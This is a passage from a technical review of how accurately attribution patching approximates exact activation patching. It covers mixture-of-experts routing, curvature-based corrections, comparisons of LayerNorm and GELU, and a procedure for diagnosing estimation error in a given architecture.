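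Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used fixed routes for the exact patching experiments in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored parts of the original computation at the last position. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole output of layer 44's experts raised the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 0.90. Restoring the contribution of a single expert raised it by 0.46, about half as much.

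In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected in layer 19 helped less than other active experts there. The two experts that the router originally chose did better together than other pairs. Restoring a layer's output can therefore bring back the right answer even when no single expert is responsible. They state that their results describe each expert's contribution under the observed routes, not what would happen if someone removed the expert and the model rerouted.

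Yoon and colleagues changed the routes deliberately, a method they call counterfactual routing. They replaced the selected experts in one layer with 32 alternative sets of the same size, running the rest of the model each time, and measured the probability of each next token in correct solutions to mathematics problems. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts made almost no difference for most tokens. But for the 7% of tokens to which the alternatives gave an average probability of 50% or less, the router's original set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time. The best set raised the probability from 40.2% to 60.6%. Part of this gain comes from choosing the best set after seeing the results, so a better router could not be expected to achieve all of it.

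In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) removed one expert at a time, shared its weight among the others and recorded how much the prediction error rose. They then used these measurements to favour important experts that the router would have scored too low, and gave more experts to layers where factual knowledge seemed to matter most. These changes improved factual accuracy by 3.1% on average without increasing the total number of experts run.

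Both studies found useful experts that the model had not selected. Attribution patching could not have shortlisted those experts, because their outputs do not appear in the gradient. Finding them requires running them, as these studies did, or recording their outputs, as Xu and colleagues' correction does.

A researcher with enough compute to run a patch exactly can measure both effects by running it once with free routes and once with the stored ones. The difference between the two effects is the contribution of rerouting.

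## Which features cause the error in a whole model

For mixture-of-experts models, holding the experts fixed removed almost all the error, which suggests a single cause. The evidence for ordinary transformers is less direct. The formulas for single layers show how each feature can make a gradient estimate wrong, but even together they do not predict the error for a patch that passes through many layers.

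### How errors combine across layers

Suppose a patch changes a from 1 to 3, and the effect passes through two layers, the first of which computes a². The first layer's output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8, but the gradient estimate of that change is 4, half the true change.

If the second layer also squares its input, its output goes from 1 to 81. The gradient estimate for this layer alone, given an input change of 8, is 2 × 8 = 16, a fifth of the true change of 80. Together, the two layers compute a⁴, whose gradient estimate is 4 × 2 = 8. This is a tenth of the true change, the product of the two layers' separate fractions, ½ × ⅕.

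If the second layer takes the square root instead, its output goes from 1 to 3. The first-order estimate for that layer alone is ½ × 8 = 4, twice the true change of 2. But the two layers together return a, so the estimate across both is exact.

| Second layer | First layer: estimate ÷ true change | Second layer: estimate ÷ true change | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| h² | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| √h | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
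| h (linear) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Replacing the square root with a linear layer makes the overall estimate worse, although the linear layer has no error of its own. In a real network, a patch also reaches the output along many paths, and errors along different paths can add up or cancel.

Zhang and Wang don't state a theorem for the full depth of a network. A bound built layer by layer would need terms for the interactions between layers, and it can grow multiplicatively with depth. Instead, they treat everything after the patch as one function and measure its curvature directly.

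### The reliability score

Their study covers GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which range from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. To find untrustworthy estimates without running exact patches, they compare the second-order term with the first-order estimate:

R̃ = |½ δᵀHδ| / |Δ̂|.

At a score of 1, the omitted curvature term is as large as the estimate, so including it could double the estimate or cancel it. For a², R̃ is 1 for a patch from 1 to 3 and 0.1 for a patch from 1 to 1.2. Both values equal the true error divided by the estimate, because a² has no terms above second order.

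The score can miss errors that come from higher-order terms. In the earlier attention example, lowering a key's margin from 0 to −12 gives an estimate six times too large, but R̃ is 0 because the sigmoid has no curvature at 0.

A score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates for 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. It caught 89% of the estimates with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had an error that large. The score separated good from bad estimates much more reliably when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches, or the quarter with the smallest effects.

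### Single-step and multi-step corrections

The correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, using a Hessian-vector product (HVP). For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each:

Δ̂_K = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], with aₖ = a + (k − 1)δ/K.

For M = a³ and a patch from 1 to 3, the true effect is 26. The gradient estimate is 6, the single-step correction gives 18, and the two-step correction gives 24. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error from 8 to 2, in line with the 1/K² bound.

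The tests covered attention heads on three tasks: IOI, predicting a later year, and recalling a fact. The corrupted IOI prompts swap the names, while those for the other two tasks replace the third token with a random one. The metric is the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

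| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Pythia-410M, later year | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 | 39.65 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |
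| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 | 63.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 | 25.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, later year | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – | 89.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
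| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – | 21.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |

On IOI, five steps reduced the error from 18.07% to 2.97% in GPT-2 and from 19.78% to 3.54% in Llama-3.1-8B. Curvature therefore accounts for most of the error in these two cases.

On Pythia-410M's IOI prompts, a single step raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the curvature at the starting point no longer describes the path. Taking three or more steps avoids the overshoot, but adding a third-order Taylor term does not.

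The corrections change the overall ranking of heads very little, but they can affect which heads near the cut-off are included in a circuit. With five steps, the method recovered 83.2% of the true top five heads on GPT-2's later-year task, up from 70.1%. The GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th moved up to 12th with one step. Its reliability score was 1.32, so the threshold of 0.3 would have flagged it.

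### The cost of the correction

For all components together, the single-step correction takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. This speed comes from computing one Hessian-vector product for every component at once. By the algebra, such a product gives component i the term

δᵢᵀ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ,

which includes its interactions with all the other components as well as its own curvature, δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ. The interactions can be much larger. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured the combined size of each head's interactions with the model's other 1,151 heads, and for the median head it was 77 times the head's own curvature.

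Correcting the estimate for a single component requires its own Hessian-vector product, which takes more computation than patching that component exactly. On IOI prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues needed 18.7 seconds per layer to correct 256 selected neurons, which left a total error of 1.32% of the total true effect. Exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates was faster and slightly more accurate, taking 2.6 seconds and leaving an error of 1.29%.

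### The error left on factual tasks

On the factual tasks, the five-step correction still leaves errors of 32% to 64%. Higher-order curvature is unlikely to explain them, because the correction and integrated gradients differ by at most half a percentage point in the three factual tests that include both. Two different approximations of the same integral would rarely agree so closely unless both had nearly converged.

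Zhang and Wang compute integrated gradients along each head's own path, where completeness guarantees the exact effect given enough points. The estimates should therefore have matched exact patching if they had converged. On Pythia-410M's IOI prompts, however, the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35.

Something other than ordinary curvature therefore seems to cause the error. The metric may change abruptly between the sampled points, rounding may distort the gradients, or the exact runs and the estimates may perform slightly different interventions. These are conjectures that Zhang and Wang do not investigate. The same five-step correction left errors below 0.5% of the average effect in the mixture-of-experts models when their routes were fixed, although the edits in those models were small.

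### Where the patch enters

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network after the patched component, because the curvature of a neuron's activation function hardly correlated with that of the metric. Their own results for different patch locations suggest a different explanation for neurons. These are median relative errors:

| Patched component | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
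|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention head | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, before its GELU | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after its GELU | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before its GELU | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neuron, after its GELU | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
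| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

A patch before the GELU and a patch after it pass through the same later layers. The earlier patch passes through only one extra nonlinearity, the GELU, yet its error is six to eight times as large. For these neurons, the activation function seems to cause most of the error.

A test on the last layer of Pythia-410M also suggests that later layers don't cause most of the error. In that layer, only the GELU and the final normalization separate a neuron's input from the logits. If later layers caused most of the error, it should have been much smaller here than the 35.2% measured across layers, but it was still 33.3% with the raw logit as the metric. With log-probability it was 40.9%, so the conversion to probabilities adds some error too.

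The low correlation does not contradict this, because the comparison left out how strongly each neuron's output affects the metric (see the section on gated MLPs).

The study's conclusion fits attention heads better, since a patched head output bypasses that head's own softmax. It may also fit MLP outputs and the residual stream, but those patches pass through every later normalization, softmax and MLP. The Hessian combines the effects of all these operations, so the study cannot attribute the error to any one of them.

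The theory behind the correction also assumes that the metric is smooth along the path. GELU, SiLU and softmax satisfy this assumption, as does normalization unless the vector's variance comes close to zero, but top-k routing does not. None of the seven models has routed experts or state-space layers.

### GIM's accuracy for single heads

GIM, which freezes normalization scales and changes the gradients of softmax and products, had a larger error than attribution patching in 12 of the 13 comparisons in the results table. Part of the difference could arise because halving gradients shrinks the estimates. But GIM was also worse at selecting heads, recovering fewer of the true top five in eight of nine tests. For facts in Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 24% of them, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

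In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.6% for heads and from 35.2% to 31.4% for neurons patched before the GELU. It can therefore improve the typical estimate while making the most important ones worse.

Zhang and Wang note that GIM has a different purpose, which is to find edges that make up a faithful circuit, including edges that work together. The circuit benchmark results reflect this difference. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction scored 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2, the same as GIM scored in Edin and colleagues' tests. In Qwen2.5, the correction scored 1.76 on IOI and 1.33 on multiple-choice questions, compared with GIM's 2.02 and 2.47. The two teams ran the benchmark separately, so small differences mean little.

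A researcher who wants to know the effect of patching one head has no reason to prefer GIM on this evidence. GIM remains useful for building circuits, although Edin and colleagues say that a deeper theory is still needed to explain why each of its changes improves faithfulness.

### Reconciling LayerNorm removal with RelP

Two results for GPT-2 Small seem to conflict. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, and attribution patching of the residual stream did not improve. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues kept LayerNorm but froze its scale in the backward pass, and the correlation with exact patching for the residual stream rose from 0.753 to 0.968. The second result suggests that normalization causes the error, but if so, removing LayerNorm should also have helped.

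The most obvious difference is that RelP also freezes the activation factor Φ(z) in each GELU, while the model without LayerNorm still has ordinary GELUs. The errors from LayerNorm and GELU can offset each other. For example, in the earlier patch from (3, 4) to (0, 4), the first normalized coordinate could feed a GELU neuron whose output is the metric. The table shows the result of holding each factor at its unpatched value, in both the exact run and the estimate.

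| Held fixed | Exact effect | Gradient estimate | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.680 | −0.564 | 0.117 |
| Normalization scale | −0.680 | −0.881 | 0.200 |
| Activation factor | −0.680 | −0.436 | 0.245 |
| Both | −0.680 | −0.680 | 0 |

The ordinary gradient of the normalization makes the estimate too small, while the slope of the GELU makes it too large. Fixing the scale alone, as in the model without LayerNorm, leaves only the GELU's error and makes the estimate worse. Fixing both, as RelP does, makes the estimate exact.

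The example reproduces the pattern of the two experiments, but it doesn't show that the same thing happens in GPT-2. It has only one neuron, and its patch sets the neuron's input to zero, which is the case where freezing works best. The idea that errors offset each other in GPT-2 is a conjecture. There is better evidence that the GELU matters, from the errors before and after it in Pythia.

The studies also score accuracy differently. Baroni and colleagues add up absolute errors, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report a correlation, which ignores any error that multiplies all the estimates by the same factor. RelP could therefore improve the relative sizes of the estimated effects without reducing the absolute errors as much. Nobody has measured how much of the conflict this difference in scoring explains.

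Another possibility is that retraining moved the error elsewhere. Baroni and colleagues found other changes inside the models without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Baroni and colleagues also suggest that attention layers and MLPs have to handle more variable inputs without LayerNorm. This could increase the curvature of the softmax and the GELUs, but that too is a conjecture, because no one has measured the curvature before and after removing LayerNorm.

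Softmax is a less likely explanation for the conflict. RelP uses the ordinary gradient for attention and still reaches a correlation of 0.968, so softmax errors cannot badly distort the relative sizes of these estimates unless errors from freezing offset them. This may not hold for larger models, since RelP's correlation for the residual stream is only 0.549 in Qwen2-7B.

A small experiment could separate these explanations by applying RelP's normalization and activation rules to the original GPT-2 Small, first separately and then together, and applying the activation rule to the published model without LayerNorm. The results should include both the correlation and the absolute error for each run. If the activation rule greatly improves the estimates in the model without LayerNorm, the GELUs were the main remaining source of error there. If it does not, retraining or another nonlinearity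 becomes a more likely cause.

### Errors in a few components

How widely the error is spread depends on the components. Among the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, the error was spread much more widely than in the GPT-2 test, where four components accounted for most of it. Exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates reduced the total error by only 12% on IOI and 6% on factual completion, and by 35% on subject-verb agreement, with thousands of small errors making up the rest.

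The errors of the components with the largest estimates are also a poor guide to the errors of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons by the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B. The correction worked only when they took the median from a sample of neurons with both large and small estimates.

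For many heads, the error recurs from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues used this recurring error to correct estimates of average effects in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their method, Guided-AP, measures some exact effects on 50 groups of prompts, computes each measured head's average error, and adds it to that head's average estimate on 100 new groups. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the average estimates by 75% and 79% in the two models, although it measured only 13% to 18% of the heads.

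The correction does not always transfer. It increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they chose which heads to measure on each prompt by the size of the heads' estimates. A head's error may be different on prompts where its estimate is large.

Recurring errors suggest a systematic cause. Guided-AP does not identify that cause, but it can narrow the search. If a few heads account for most of the error, a researcher can run controlled experiments on those heads alone.

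### Two robot models

Wulff and Cangelosi found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in π0.5 (r = 0.089, p = 0.49), whereas the two agreed closely in GR00T N1.7. They patched the output of the attention block in each layer of the module that generates the robot's movements. Their metric was the squared error between the model's predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

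For instructions with reversed directions, the estimated effects in four layers of π0.5 were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were around −0.05 to −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation as the cause. The directional prompts don't fully explain the error, because leaving them out raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which is still not significant, and the Pearson correlation only to 0.097.

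The squared error alone cannot explain the negative effects. It always curves upwards, so if the predicted movement responded linearly to the patch, the exact effect could never be lower than the gradient estimate. With both effects defined as in the paper, the exact ones were far lower, so some nonlinearity inside π0.5 must contribute.

It is unknown which features cause the error in a whole model. GR00T's movement module reads the instruction through separate cross-attention layers, while π0.5's shares its attention layers with the vision-language model. The models also differ in their training and the networks they build on. Wulff and Cangelosi noticed that the estimates in π0.5 were worst in early layers, which have more nonlinear steps after them. But GR00T's module has 32 layers and its estimates were good, so depth alone does not predict failure.

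### A test for a given architecture

For a new model, a researcher can look for the cause of the error by freezing one feature at a time, which means storing a value from the unpatched run and reusing it everywhere after the patch. The researcher has to freeze the feature in both the exact run and the estimate, because otherwise the two would involve different interventions.

| Feature | Value to hold fixed |
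|---|---|
| Layer normalization | The scale, σ or r |
| Gated MLP | The gate g, or only its activation factor |
| Softmax attention | The attention weights |
| State-space recurrence | The decay, write and read factors |
| Top-k routing | The selected experts, but not their gate weights |

1. Choose a sample of components that includes both large and small estimates, and compute the exact effect Δ and the estimate Δ̂ for each, in 32-bit precision if possible.
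2. For a few of them, average many gradients along the component's own path. In a model without routing, the result should approach Δ. If it does not, the metric changes abruptly somewhere, or the code for the two methods does not perform the same intervention.
3. Freeze one feature F in both calculations to get Δ_F and Δ̂_F.
4. For each patch, compare the remaining error, |Δ_F − Δ̂_F|, with the original error, |Δ − Δ̂|. Also measure how far freezing moved the true effect, |Δ_F − Δ|.

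If the error disappears and the effect barely changes, the feature caused most of the error but contributes little to the effect. The frozen estimate Δ̂_F is then a good estimate of the original effect, and it still takes one backward pass to compute.

If freezing a feature removes the error but changes the effect a lot, the feature is part of how the patch works. Freezing it then measures a different effect, and a better repair is to compute the feature's response, for example by recalculating the softmax or predicting the new route. The effects with and without freezing need to be compared patch by patch. In the mixture-of-experts experiments, fixing the routes hardly changed the average effect size but changed many individual effects considerably.

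If freezing any one feature alone doesn't reduce the error, the next step is to freeze features in pairs. The errors from two features can offset each other, as in the example with normalization and a GELU.
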